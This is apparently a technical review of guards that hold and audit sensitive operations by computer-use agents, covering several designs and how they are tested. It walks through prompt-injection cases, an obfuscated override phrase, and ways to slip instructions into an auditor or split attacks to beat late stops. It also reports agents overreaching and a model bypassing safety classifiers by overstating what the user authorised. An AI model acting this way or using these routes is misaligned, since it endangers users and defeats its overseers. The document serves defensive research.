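# Interception-and-audit defences for computer-use agents: how sensitive operations are held until they are checked against the task

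## What does an interception-and-audit guard do, and what is it for?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, using the network, clicking and typing. An interception-and-audit guard is software that sits between the agent and the machine. When the agent is about to do something sensitive, such as opening a file of passwords or connecting to an unknown host, the guard holds the operation, checks it against what the user asked for, and then allows or refuses it.

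Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the test, follows a reference to a configuration file, and finds a comment saying that the project's .env file must be uploaded to a certain web address for validation before any test can pass. Many developers keep passwords and access keys in .env files. The agent treats the comment as part of the task and issues a command to upload the file. The guard holds the upload before anything leaves the machine. Nothing in the task calls for sending credentials to an address the user never mentioned, so the guard refuses the upload. The agent receives an error and goes back to the test.

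Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check in the company's coding agent and gives nearly the same example. That check never reads the file with the planted comment. It doesn't need to, because sending credentials to an outside address conflicts with the request, whatever prompted it.

### The agent loop and the four steps

The agent works in a loop. The model reads the task context, meaning the user's request and the work so far, and writes a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a program. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and writes the next tool call. The loop ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool call. Agents that work through the screen follow the same cycle. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones,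 Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as taking a screenshot, reasoning about it, clicking or typing, and observing the effect.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSentinel*, an early guard of this kind, write one turn of the loop as a function on a pair (c, o). Here c is the task context and o is the outside environment: files, processes, the network. The model picks an action from the context alone, a = T_LLM(c), and the turn then gives

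T(c, o) = [T_int(a, c), T_ext(a, o)]

The action thus changes both what the model will read next and the state of the machine. Whatever the agent fetches ends up in c, and the model chooses its next action from c alone, so a stranger who can write to a web page the agent fetches can influence that choice. Damage to the machine happens in T_ext. The guard puts its check there and does not change how the model chooses a.

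The check has four steps. First, the guard *intercepts* an operation that is about to take effect. It lets most operations through with at most a log entry, but *holds* those that its policy marks as sensitive by pausing the process behind them. To the agent, the tool just seems slow. An auditor, which may be a set of fixed rules, a language model or both, then *audits* the operation by comparing it with the task context. It may also use an execution trace, the record of the processes, file accesses and network connections that the agent's actions have caused. Finally, the guard *releases or refuses* the operation. The process continues after a release, but if the guard refuses, the operation fails or the guard kills the process, and the agent usually gets a message that lets it try another approach. The guard also needs a default for when no verdict arrives in time, either refusing the operation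 (failing closed) or allowing it (failing open).

Unlike a monitor, such a guard holds a sensitive operation until it has been checked. A monitor can accurately report that an agent uploaded a key, but the alert comes after the key has leaked.

### Processes, system calls and the kernel

A *process* is a running program. It can start other processes, which are called its *children*, and it is their *parent*. The agent's main process and all its descendants form the process tree. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent reads a log file by running the command `cat /tmp/server.log` through a shell. The agent starts a process for the shell, bash, which then starts the program cat.

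None of these processes can access the disk or the network directly. To open a file or connect to a host, a program has to make a *system call*, a request for the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to do it. In the failing-test example, the agent's tool call is one line of text. The shell that runs it starts an upload program, which makes one system call to open the .env file and another to connect to the address.

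A tool call may reveal very little about the system calls it leads to. An agent can ask to "run the tests" when a script among the tests uploads data. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent's own record of a tool call contains the tool's name, inputs and outputs, but not what its processes did in between. They therefore count an action as safe only if every sensitive operation inside it is safe.

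Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, which presents a guard named Argus. They argue that a security-sensitive act on the machine ends as a system call, whichever model, prompt or tool is involved. They cite an experiment by Hackett and colleagues in which spelling "ignore all instructions" as "1gn0r3 411 1n57ruc710n5" got past commercial filters for malicious text at rates of up to 100%, and the target model still followed the instruction. Even when odd spelling hides an instruction from a filter, the upload still needs a system call to connect.

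AgentSentinel and Argus both reach this point with *eBPF*, a Linux mechanism that runs small programs inside the kernel when particular events occur, without changing the kernel's own code. Faulty kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the kernel verifies each program before loading it. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), which uses eBPF to track what agents' processes do to files, the verifier rejects any program that it cannot show to have, among other things, bounded control flow and valid memory accesses.

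What an eBPF program can do depends on where it attaches. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) compares several attachment points. *Linux Security Module hooks* are places where the kernel runs a security check before a sensitive operation completes, and a program attached there can block the operation by returning an error. A program attached to a tracepoint runs after the event has occurred, so it can only raise an alert.

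A serious drawback of working in the kernel, though, is that a call to connect to an address doesn't show why the agent made it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they run, rates kernel-level enforcement as the hardest to bypass of all the architectures it considers, but rates the kernel's access to the user's request as "none". A guard that works only there can enforce fixed rules about addresses and file paths, but it cannot judge whether an operation fits what the user wanted. To judge that, a guard has to get the task context from software above the kernel and match it to the system calls, and much of the difficulty in building these guards seems to lie in that matching. Claude Code's auto mode instead checks tool calls, where it has the user's request but cannot see the system calls.

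### Where the harm comes from

*Prompt injection* is the danger researchers have measured most. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a source file, to divert it from the user's task. Kashyap and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. Jones and colleagues note that computer-use agents typically work inside the user's own session, with the user's logins and privileges, so other systems cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's.

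*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the agent worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, 3.13% of attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks.

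Newer models do better, some much better. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, has since built a benchmark from attacks that transferred well between models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results from September 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1, rising to 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. A guard is still useful even at the best of these rates because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, so if that rate carried over to real mail, the attacker could expect about one success.

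An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's account of auto mode distinguishes overreach, where the agent understands the goal but exceeds what the user authorised (for instance, by using a credential it found), from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. The company's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, one that tried to change the structure of a live database, and one that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Anthropic classes all three as overreach, although the last looks at least as much like a mistake, and the line between the two is probably not sharp. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) presents a benchmark of such situations, in which every user instruction is benign and the harm becomes apparent only as the agent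 carries out the task.

The harm can also start in *malicious local software*. Hu and colleagues consider agents that come bundled with a doctored browser or other tool, and agents that install a package whose name the model made up and an attacker later registered. The tool call may look proper while the damage happens in a child process hidden from both the user and the model.

The remaining case is a *misaligned model*, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice. Its September system card does report rare cases of related behaviour, caught by internal monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic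 judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, which would make this overreach rather than misalignment, although the model was bypassing the guard itself.

Each of these causes does harm only through an operation, so a guard can compare that operation with the user's request without knowing what led to it. Anthropic draws this conclusion for the four causes on its list, which leaves out local software, and Hu and colleagues draw it for their wider set of threats. Defending against the causes themselves would require a different remedy for each. For example, filtering injected text does not stop an agent from deleting too much on its own initiative, nor does better training of the model protect against a doctored browser.

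The argument holds only if the harmful operation differs visibly from what the task calls for, as uploading a credential does. But Dziemian and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the harmful action stays close to the agent's work. In one type of scenario, an injection steers a coding agent from fixing a bug to inserting a backdoor. The agent then edits a source file in the project, as the user requested, and only the content of the edit is wrong. A user who intends harm poses a similar problem, because the request itself calls for the harmful operation.

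### False blocks and misses

An auditor can make two kinds of error. In a *false block*, the guard refuses a harmless operation, and in a *miss*, it allows a harmful one. The false-block rate is the share of harmless operations that the guard refuses, and the miss rate is the share of harmful operations that it allows.

An auditor that stops more harmful operations tends to stop more harmless ones too, because the two can look identical to it. When Anthropic examined the harmful operations its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had mostly recognised the dangerous act but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent started overwriting the change history on the server. Some users who give that instruction would accept the overwrite, and others would be appalled.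 An auditor that requires explicit permission would block the overwrite even for users who would accept it, while a lenient one would allow it even for users who wouldn't.

Auto mode checks tool calls in two stages, and adding the second reduces false blocks but increases misses. The first stage is a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking. It refused 8.5% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's real traffic and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone too far. The second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Per thousand harmless tool calls, that means 4 refusals instead of 85, which explains why a company might accept the extra misses.

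An auditor with better information can reduce both misses and wrongful blocks, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. The information it sees also affects which kind of error it tends to make. When Anthropic tested a version that saw the tool calls but not the user's messages, it had the fewest misses of the variants tested, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead in this literature because their meanings vary. Anthropic calls a refused harmless action a false positive, while Hu and colleagues use the term for the opposite error, a malicious operation that the guard accepts. They also count tasks, whereas Anthropic counts single actions. The difference matters because the auditor has a hundred chances to be wrong in a task with a hundred sensitive operations.

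## How does AgentSentinel hold and audit an operation?

Hu and colleagues presented AgentSentinel at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2025. It has four parts. A small client inside the agent's program reports the agent's current task to a monitoring server. A tracer in the operating system records what the agent's processes do and suspends any process that attempts a sensitive operation. An auditor then decides whether the process may continue. Hu and colleagues designed AgentSentinel so that developers could add it to an existing agent, because new agents appear too quickly for anyone to redesign each one securely.

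### The formal model

The model of the agent loop given earlier, T(c, o), extends an idea from *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggested treating a language model as a *state transformer* to keep different users' sessions with one agent separate. A state transformer, a notion from functional programming, is a function that takes the current state and returns a result and the next state. For a language model, the state is the conversation so far, and the function returns an answer and the updated conversation. Such functions can be chained, so a series of reasoning steps or tool calls can be written as one larger function.

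Hu and colleagues use this to insert a guard into the loop. The guarded turn wraps the choice of action, the context update T_int and the outside effect T_ext each in a securing function:

T_safe(c, o) = [T_secCtx(a′, T_int(a′, c)), T_secEff(a′, T_ext(a′, o))], where a′ = T_secAct(T_LLM(c))

T_secAct can change the action before it runs, T_secCtx can change what the model reads next, and T_secEff can change what happens to the machine. To specify a guard, one has to define all three. AgentSentinel's definitions are short:

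- T_secAct(a) = a
- T_secCtx(a, c) = c with a security alert appended if a is unsafe, and otherwise c
- T_secEff(a, o) = PE(o) if a is unsafe, and otherwise o

The first line means that the guard does not change the proposed action. Hu and colleagues let the agent issue any tool call so that the guard would not reduce what the agent can do. The second line adds an alert to the context when an action turns out to be unsafe.

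PE in the third line stands for partial execution. When the guard stops a tool halfway, the changes the tool has already made remain, because AgentSentinel has no step that rolls them back. Suppose a script installs a package, edits a configuration file and then tries to connect to an attacker's server. If the auditor flags only the connection, the guard kills the script, but the package and the edited file remain.

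The notation is a little loose. Taken literally, the formula gives T_secEff the environment after the whole action has finished, when there would be nothing left to prevent. PE(o) makes sense only as the machine's state when the guard stopped the tool. The formula also does not specify whether the remaining effects include the refused operation itself, and this matters a great deal in practice.

### The client inside the agent

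AgentSentinel's server compares operations with the task, which it receives from a client inside the agent. The client is a 170-line Python package that a developer calls from a few places in the agent loop. It first connects to the server and sends the agent's process ID and the files the agent depends on. It then collects the user's request, the model's messages and tool results, but sends them only when the agent is about to run a tool.

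The agent starts the tool without waiting for a reply to this notification. An operation is held only if one of the tool's processes later attempts something sensitive. When a tool returns an error, the client queries the server to check whether the guard caused it. If so, the client appends the server's alert to the error message, which is the only change it makes to the model's input.

In one of Hu and colleagues' case studies, a user wanted to delete every subdirectory with a certain name, and the agent wrote a single command to find and delete them all. The auditor refused it because links inside the directory might lead to critical parts of the system. After reading the alert, the agent instead listed the matching directories and then deleted them one by one. Hu and colleagues count this as detecting a new threat, but they concede that the delete command follows such links only in a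 special case. Since the user had also asked for the deletions, the refusal could also be called a false block.

The client's algorithm differs slightly from the formal model, in which every unsafe action produces an alert. The client checks for an alert only after a tool error, so if the guard killed a background process and the main command still finished normally, the agent would apparently never receive the alert.

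Not waiting for the server may also cause false blocks. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) compare AgentSentinel with their own guard for software engineering agents. They attribute 29 of AgentSentinel's 36 false blocks in attack-free runs to the auditor judging an event against an outdated tool context. A tool that starts before the server has processed the notification would produce this error, though they don't say that this was the cause.

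Kashyap and colleagues raise a different objection to the client, that installing it requires modifying the agent. Their own guard, Argus, attaches to an agent from outside.

### A protocol with no off switch

The client, on the agent's side, sends the server four kinds of request: connect, start tracing, report a new tool call, and fetch information about an intervention. The server only replies to these requests.

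The server keeps a status number that starts at 0. A connect request raises it to 1, and a request to start tracing then raises it to 2. The server accepts the other two requests only at status 2. No request lowers the number, so once tracing has begun, the agent cannot ask for it to stop. If either side makes an error in the procedure, communication halts.

The client connects and starts the tracing before it passes on the task. This order matters because the agent is most trustworthy before it has read anything. Once the agent starts reading web pages and files, an injected instruction could tell it to turn off its own guard, but by then the protocol has no request that would do so.

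This protects the tracing better than it protects the client's reports. The client runs as part of the agent's program, so an attacker who altered that program could presumably send the server a false description of the task. The tracer would still record the real operations, but the auditor would compare them with the wrong request.

### The probes

Hu and colleagues built the tracer with eBPF and Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks. *LSM BPF Programs* (2020), part of the Linux kernel documentation, says this combination lets privileged users set system-wide access and audit policies. A program attached to an LSM hook returns zero to allow the operation or an error value to block it (eBPF Docs, *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*).

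AgentSentinel has 16 probes. Hu and colleagues name ten operations that the probes cover, plus domain name lookups, so some operations presumably need more than one probe. Each probe logs what it observes and has a configurable policy that selects certain events for enforcement. When a selected event occurs, the tracer suspends the process responsible.

Four of the operations concern processes. *Fork* creates a new process, *exec* loads a program into it, *kill* sends a signal to a process (usually to end it), and *exit* is the end of a process. By following forks and execs, the tracer can reconstruct which programs a tool call started and which of those programs started others.

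The tracer records the whole process tree but holds operations only down to level 4, a limit set by Hu and colleagues. The main process is at level 1, its children are at level 2, and so on. When the agent runs `cat` through a shell, the shell is at level 2 and `cat` is at level 3, so the tracer can hold operations from both. If a script starts a program that starts another program, the chain soon passes level 4, and the tracer only logs operations beyond that point. In the tests, a malicious event at level 5 escaped the audit this way.

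For files, the probes cover *open*, *remove* and *rename*. Writing one large file can cause many separate write events, so the tracer omits those and records only that a process opened the file, and whether for reading or writing. This keeps the log manageable, since even a simple command opens several files. To run `cat`, for example, the system has to load the shell, the program itself and various configuration files. Without write events, the auditor can tell that a process opened a source file for writing but not what it wrote.

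The network probes cover *connect*, *listen* and *accept*. The *connect* probe shows which outside addresses the agent's processes contact, and the other two show when a process offers a service and who connects to it. The kernel handles only numerical addresses in these calls, which are of little use to an auditor. A program that fetches a web page usually looks up the domain name before connecting to its address, so AgentSentinel records these lookups in a table that links each address to its domain. When a process later connects to one of these addresses, the tracer can report the domain as well.

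AgentSentinel's auditor receives the domain name for a network connection but not the full web address or the content of the request, which gives it little basis for a verdict. A connection to the same code-hosting site could upload a stolen key or download a harmless library, and telling them apart requires the missing details. In Joos and Pradel's tests, the auditor classified the connection to the attacker's server as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks.

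### The audit, step by step

Hu and colleagues illustrate the audit with a task in which the agent tries to kill a particular process. When the agent runs a shell command to do this, the tracer suspends the shell.

The auditor receives the held event, the trace of the current tool call so far, any new messages from the client, and a flag that shows whether a new tool call has begun. It first applies fixed rules, which match the event against known patterns. One rule prevents the agent's processes from killing the guard's main auditing process. A rule can allow the operation, refuse it or return "unknown", and the audit continues only if the result is unknown.

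If a new tool call has begun, a language model updates a running summary of the task with the new messages and reports whether the task has changed.

The auditor next checks the held operation against a cache of operations it has already approved for a single use, for the current task or for every task. If the task has changed, it first discards the single-use approvals and those for the previous task. If the cache contains the held operation, the auditor resumes the process immediately.

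This step relies on a correct summary. In one test, Hu and colleagues ran two unrelated tasks in a row with GPT-4-Turbo as the model. The summariser detected the change of task and the auditor cleared the cache, but the new summary still included the old task. The auditor therefore kept classifying operations that suited the first task as safe during the second.

If the cache has no result for the held operation, the auditor extracts the relevant part of the trace. It arranges this as a chain of processes, from the agent's main process down through parent and child to the process that attempted the operation. For each process, the chain gives the process number, program path, command-line arguments, whether it is a shell, and its recorded file and network operations. The auditor leaves out operations it has already approved, which keeps the query short.

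In the example, the language model then receives roughly the following:

- the task summary: the agent is to kill process 2041
- the held operation: process 2077 is trying to send a kill signal to process 2041
- the process chain: 2041, the agent's main process, started 2077, a shell running the kill command

The command `kill 2041` does not show what process 2041 is. The chain shows that a child process is about to kill its parent, and that the parent is the agent, so the model classifies the operation as unsafe.

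The user's request calls for this operation, so checking only whether it fits the task would have let it through. Hu and colleagues include attacks by users on the agent's own machinery in their threat model, so the auditor has to detect harmful operations even when the user wants them. They gave the auditor only general security instructions, with no rules for particular attacks.

The language model returns a verdict, an explanation and a list of the operations it marks as verified. The auditor adds the verified operations to the cache and stores the explanation, which the client can fetch if the tool fails. The guard then resumes or terminates the suspended process. AgentSentinel also limits the total time spent auditing each process. Once a process reaches that limit, the guard stops holding its operations and only logs them, so AgentSentinel fails open in this respect.

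Hu and colleagues were surprised to find that the language model flagged attempts to kill the agent before their rules did, even though the rules run first. This may be because starting the kill command and sending the signal are separate events. The language model may have flagged the first, before any rule about the second could be applied.

In Joos and Pradel's tests, however, AgentSentinel's auditor received no event when an attack killed a background process unrelated to the agent, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded. Perhaps the policy they used selected only signals aimed at the agent or the guard.

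### What an attacker can slip into the audit

The language model that gives the verdict could itself be manipulated by a prompt injection in the text it receives. The tracer keeps most file contents and network data from this auditor, but passes on command-line arguments because they often show what a program is about to do. An attacker who influences a command can hide instructions in those arguments, and such an attack worked when GPT-4-Turbo was the auditor.

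The task summary is more exposed to planted instructions. The client collects tool results along with the user's request, and its algorithm labels both as user messages. Instructions planted in a web page can therefore end up in the text that the summariser uses to work out what the user wants. Kashyap and colleagues rate AgentSentinel as a guard whose decisions injected text can alter, and this path seems to be a good reason for the rating. Claude Code's auto mode avoids the problem by not showing its classifier the planted text.

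### Why the tool calls are not enough

Hu and colleagues think that a guard that read only the agent's tool calls would miss too much, though it would be much simpler because it would need no kernel probes or process chains. In their example, the agent has to view a temporary file with an unfamiliar tool called `task`. The agent guesses at how the tool works and runs `task head -n 1 /tmp/test1`, which looks like a request to print the first line of the file. But `task` is a script that executes each of its arguments, so if the temporary file is a program, the command runs it.

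Neither the agent nor a guard reading the command could have known this. AgentSentinel detected the problem because the tracer recorded what `task` actually started. Hu and colleagues also tested agents on machines where they had put backdoors into everyday programs such as `ls` and `cp`. A record of tool calls would not reveal these backdoors. A guard can learn even less from a mouse click, which gives only a position on the screen.

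Removing only the system tracing from AgentSentinel made the defence far weaker. Joos and Pradel's comparison also suggests that the traces matter. In 85 of their attacks, the agent called a tool that did its advertised job but secretly did something harmful too. Drift, a defence that checks each tool call against a plan, stopped none of these attacks, while AgentSentinel stopped about half.

### Whether the hold comes in time

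Half is still a poor result for a guard that can observe the harmful operation, and the way it holds operations is part of the reason. Hu and colleagues write that a real-time defence must step in before a sensitive operation executes, but Joos and Pradel report that AgentSentinel, as they ran it, audits events after they have occurred and then kills the process. In 24 of their 340 attacks, the full harm was done even though AgentSentinel terminated the process, and in 37 more it stopped the attack only after part of it had taken effect.

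In one of the 24 cases, a tool named `validate_patch` checks a proposed code change, as described, but also deletes the system file that stores group passwords. AgentSentinel's auditor correctly flagged the deletion and the guard killed the process, but only after the file had been deleted. In some of the partial cases, an upload reached the attacker's server with its content truncated.

Joos and Pradel were testing a competitor to their own system, and they used a different agent and a newer model than Hu and colleagues had. But they checked the machine itself for the effects of each attack, such as a changed file or a request at the attacker's server, so the late stops are hard to dismiss.

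The way the kernel handles security checks suggests how an operation could finish before it is audited. A program on a security hook has to return quickly, so it cannot loop until a language model reaches a verdict. The guard therefore needs another way to pause the process, and the obvious one is to send it a stop signal. But a stop signal generally takes effect only when the process leaves the kernel to resume its own code. If the hook has already returned zero, which allows the system call, the kernel carries out the call before the process stops. This is mostly harmless when the call opens a file for reading, because the process can't read anything until the guard resumes it. A deletion, however, is already complete by then. Argus avoids this by making the kernel abandon the system call and retry it once the auditor has approved it.

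A late stop signal would explain the deleted file, but not the uploads that were cut short. A process can send data only if it keeps running after it connects, so some processes in Joos and Pradel's runs seem to have continued while the audit was still under way. It is hard to tell from the two papers whether this comes from AgentSentinel's code or from how Joos and Pradel set it up.

Joos and Pradel point out that an attacker who knew of the delay could split a larger attack into steps that each need only a single system call, with one step in each tool call. Each step would take effect even if the guard flagged every step and killed every process.

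## Where can an operation be intercepted, and how is it held before it takes effect?

AgentSentinel's late stops show that a guard needs both a good place to intercept an operation and a reliable way to hold it. Guards intercept at the tool call, at the boundary of a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) or in the kernel. Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests, and one of the tests uploads a file. A guard at the tool call has the command and the user's request but no sign of the upload. A guard at the sandbox boundary has the attempt to reach an outside host. A guard in the kernel also has the process that made the attempt and the files that process opened earlier, but not the user's request.

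| Place | What the guard can observe | What it cannot observe | What installing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, the user's request, the conversation | What the command does once it runs | A wrapper or hook in the agent's software, or a gateway in front of its tools |
| Sandbox boundary | Attempts to reach files or hosts outside the sandbox | Activity inside the sandbox, and the reason for an attempt | An environment to run the agent in, often with no change to the agent itself |
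| Kernel | The system calls that its probes cover, from every process in the tree | The user's request and the purpose of the call | Administrator rights on the machine, and a way to bring in the task context |

### At the tool call

Holding is easy here. The agent's own software starts each tool, so it can simply wait for a verdict before doing so.

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested whether one written policy leads to the same decisions wherever a guard applies it. Shaw also built the system tested, Oathpost. It can check an action in a wrapper around each tool function, in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call, or in a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can also check web requests in a proxy on the agent's network path. Wherever two of these points could handle the same test case,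 their decisions, reasons and audit records agreed across 1,865 comparisons per run.

The exception was a handful of generated cases with one unusual kind of argument, for which the hook never checked the policy. If the session failed closed, the hook blocked the call but left no record of a decision. If it failed open, which is Oathpost's default, the hook did not stop the call. The policy was correct, so reviewing it would not have revealed the problem.

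The interception points also differ in which rules they can apply. The wrapper receives every argument but not the network destination, while the proxy receives the destination but not the tool's definition. Of 1,540 test cases, 77% could not pass through the hook, but this was mostly because of how Shaw's test software was set up, so the figure overstates the hook's own limits.

A more basic limit is that a guard at the tool call cannot follow the programs that the call starts, which is why Hu and colleagues traced system calls. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the guard has the command string for a shell command, while the sandbox has the mounted files and the network boundary.

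The guard also runs inside the agent's program. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of agents that users install on their own machines, such as OpenClaw. The permission check has the same privileges as the rest of the program, so no internal boundary contains a fault elsewhere in it. If the agent runs an add-on's setup code before it reaches the permission check, the check comes too late, however good its rules are.

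### At the boundary of a sandbox

A sandbox limits which files and hosts the programs inside it can reach. Most sandboxes apply fixed rules and refuse forbidden operations at once instead of holding them. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox in which the kernel enforces every rule that can be settled before the program starts. The sandbox sends a system call to a supervising process only when the decision depends on something learned while the program is running, such as the address behind a host name. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also puts its check at a sandbox boundary.

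*Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) shows how a guard at this boundary can hold a connection while an outside program decides whether to allow it. The guard supervises a pod, which is a group of containers that the cluster software Kubernetes runs as a unit. A kernel security hook cannot wait for a decision, so the guard redirects the connection to a local interceptor. When a process in the pod tries to connect, a small eBPF program records the real destination and substitutes the interceptor's address. The connection seems to the agent to succeed.

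The interceptor reads the first bytes the agent sends and asks a verifier in a separate container for a decision. The interceptor connects to the real destination only after it receives a signed approval, so no data from a refused connection reaches the destination. If no verdict arrives by the deadline, the interceptor resets the connection, and a later approval has no effect. In Gopalakrishna's tests, the hold added a median of 4.3 milliseconds, but the tests ran on a single machine and used simple rules, and a language model would take far longer to answer.

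This requires no change to the agent and also covers child processes. But for encrypted traffic, the basic version reveals little beyond the destination and usually the server's name. AgentSentinel's auditor had the same problem. Joos and Pradel's guard, AgentBouncer, instead forces outside traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so its auditor receives the full address and body. AgentBouncer's auditor judged the connection to the attacker safe in 2 of 100 network attacks, compared with 32 for AgentSentinel's. The two guards differ in other ways, but the missing request details probably account for much of that gap. The drawback is that the proxy can read all the agent's web traffic. An extension by Gopalakrishna avoids decryption by copying what the agent writes just before it is encrypted, but it works only with encryption libraries that the guard can probe.

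According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, many agents sandbox only shell commands, so hooks, local tool servers and scripts bundled with add-ons run outside the sandbox and beyond its control. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing these too.

### In the kernel, with rules the agent writes

In security engineering, *complete mediation* means that every way of performing an operation must pass a check. The kernel comes closest to this for local operations, but it lacks the task context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws a comparison with web browsers. The operating system can restrict which files a browser writes, but only the browser can decide which cookies to send to which site. For this reason, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* does not allow vendors to claim conformance based on kernel monitoring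 alone.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to supply that meaning by letting the agent write rules that the kernel enforces. They first studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents, and found that 64% of the 2,116 statements in them tell the agent what to do or avoid. Most of these instructions concern something that software can observe on the machine, such as a command or a file change, but about three quarters of the observable ones depend on context. For example, the kernel can't enforce "Run the tests before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests, and the agent working on the project usually knows.

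ActPlane gives the agent a small language for such rules. A rule names a source (a program, file or host), an operation, an effect and a reason. The effect can block the operation before it happens, kill the process just afterwards, or only notify the agent. One published example kills any process that tries to commit code unless the test command has finished successfully since a source file last changed. A compiler turns the rule into entries that an eBPF program in the kernel checks.

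A rule like that depends on earlier events, so ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints and passes the labels from one to another. For example, a process that reads a .env file gets a label, and so do the files it later writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then block anything with that label from connecting to an outside host.

Letting an agent write its own rules is risky if an injection has already taken it over. ActPlane limits the damage by giving priority to rules that a person or another program loads before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but cannot remove or weaken those rules. Kashyap and colleagues object that injected text can still shape the rules the agent adds. Zheng and colleagues largely accept this, claiming security only for the rules loaded in advance and treating the agent's own rules as a way to help a cooperative agent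 that makes mistakes.

The enforcement test used 38 rules from the projects and five generated stretches of agent work for each, two that followed the rule and three that broke it. The violations came from a direct tool call, a script the agent had written earlier, or a supporting file behind a harmless-looking command. After any intervention, the agent could continue for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome. A violation counted as handled correctly only if the agent then went back to following the rule.

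ActPlane reached the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 cases. Three guards that work at the tool call did so in 45% to 49% of cases. These were a language-model filter, pattern matching, and FIDES (which tracks the flow of data between tools). All of them did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call guards' success rate fell almost to zero when the forbidden operation was hidden behind a harmless-looking command.

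However, the overall score depends on both whether the guard detects a violation and whether the agent then corrects itself. When Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane without its explanations, so that the agent received only an error, ActPlane still detected 75% of violations, but its score dropped to 53.7% because the agent often failed to correct itself. Detection rates are more relevant for a guard whose main job is to prevent harm, and these were 77% for ActPlane and 34% to 40% for the tool-call guards. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant cases, nearly always because the rule was too broad.

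In a second test, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, a separate agent wrote rules from each task description before the work began. Of the 106 tasks that ended in harm without a guard, ActPlane stopped the harm in 78. It missed the rest because the harm was in a chat message or a file's content, or because the change happened inside a separate service that its probes did not cover. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

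In tests by Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%. Its rules were loaded but none fired, and they never wait for a language model. The figures therefore cover the small slowdown from watching system calls, but not the delay from holding and auditing them.

### How Argus holds a system call

The kernel can refuse an operation at once when a fixed rule is enough to decide. A guard that consults a language model has to hold the operation while it waits for an answer, possibly for seconds. Joos and Pradel use seccomp, a Linux mechanism that can pass a system call to another process before the kernel carries it out. The calling program waits, and if the guard refuses the call, the program receives a permission error and resumes. Many programs can handle such an error, so a refusal need not end the command.

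Argus, by Kashyap and colleagues, uses security hooks instead. Ordinary work by a coding agent can involve tens of thousands of system calls, which is too many to hold, so Argus checks in advance only operations that can affect state outside the agent's process tree: sending data over the network, modifying files outside the working directory, deleting or replacing files that existed before the session, and signalling processes outside the tree. It denies the last of these outright. Reads, new processes and writes inside the working directory go ahead at once, and Argus checks them afterwards.

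An agent can therefore open a credential file without delay, but Argus marks the process that read it and checks more strictly when that process tries to send anything. This choice leaves the project itself less well protected, because Argus will not hold the write if the agent overwrites a source file in the working directory with something harmful.

When a process tries to connect to a host, the hold works as follows:

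1. A security hook runs Argus's program before the kernel acts. The program looks up the destination in a table of permitted targets and, if it finds a match, lets the call proceed.
2. If there is no match, the program sends the process a stop signal and returns a special error code, which makes the kernel abandon the call and mark it for a restart. All the process's threads stop before they run any more of their own code.
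3. A separate Argus process outside the kernel receives a record of the attempt and reaches a verdict, first by fixed checks and, if those do not settle it, with a language model.
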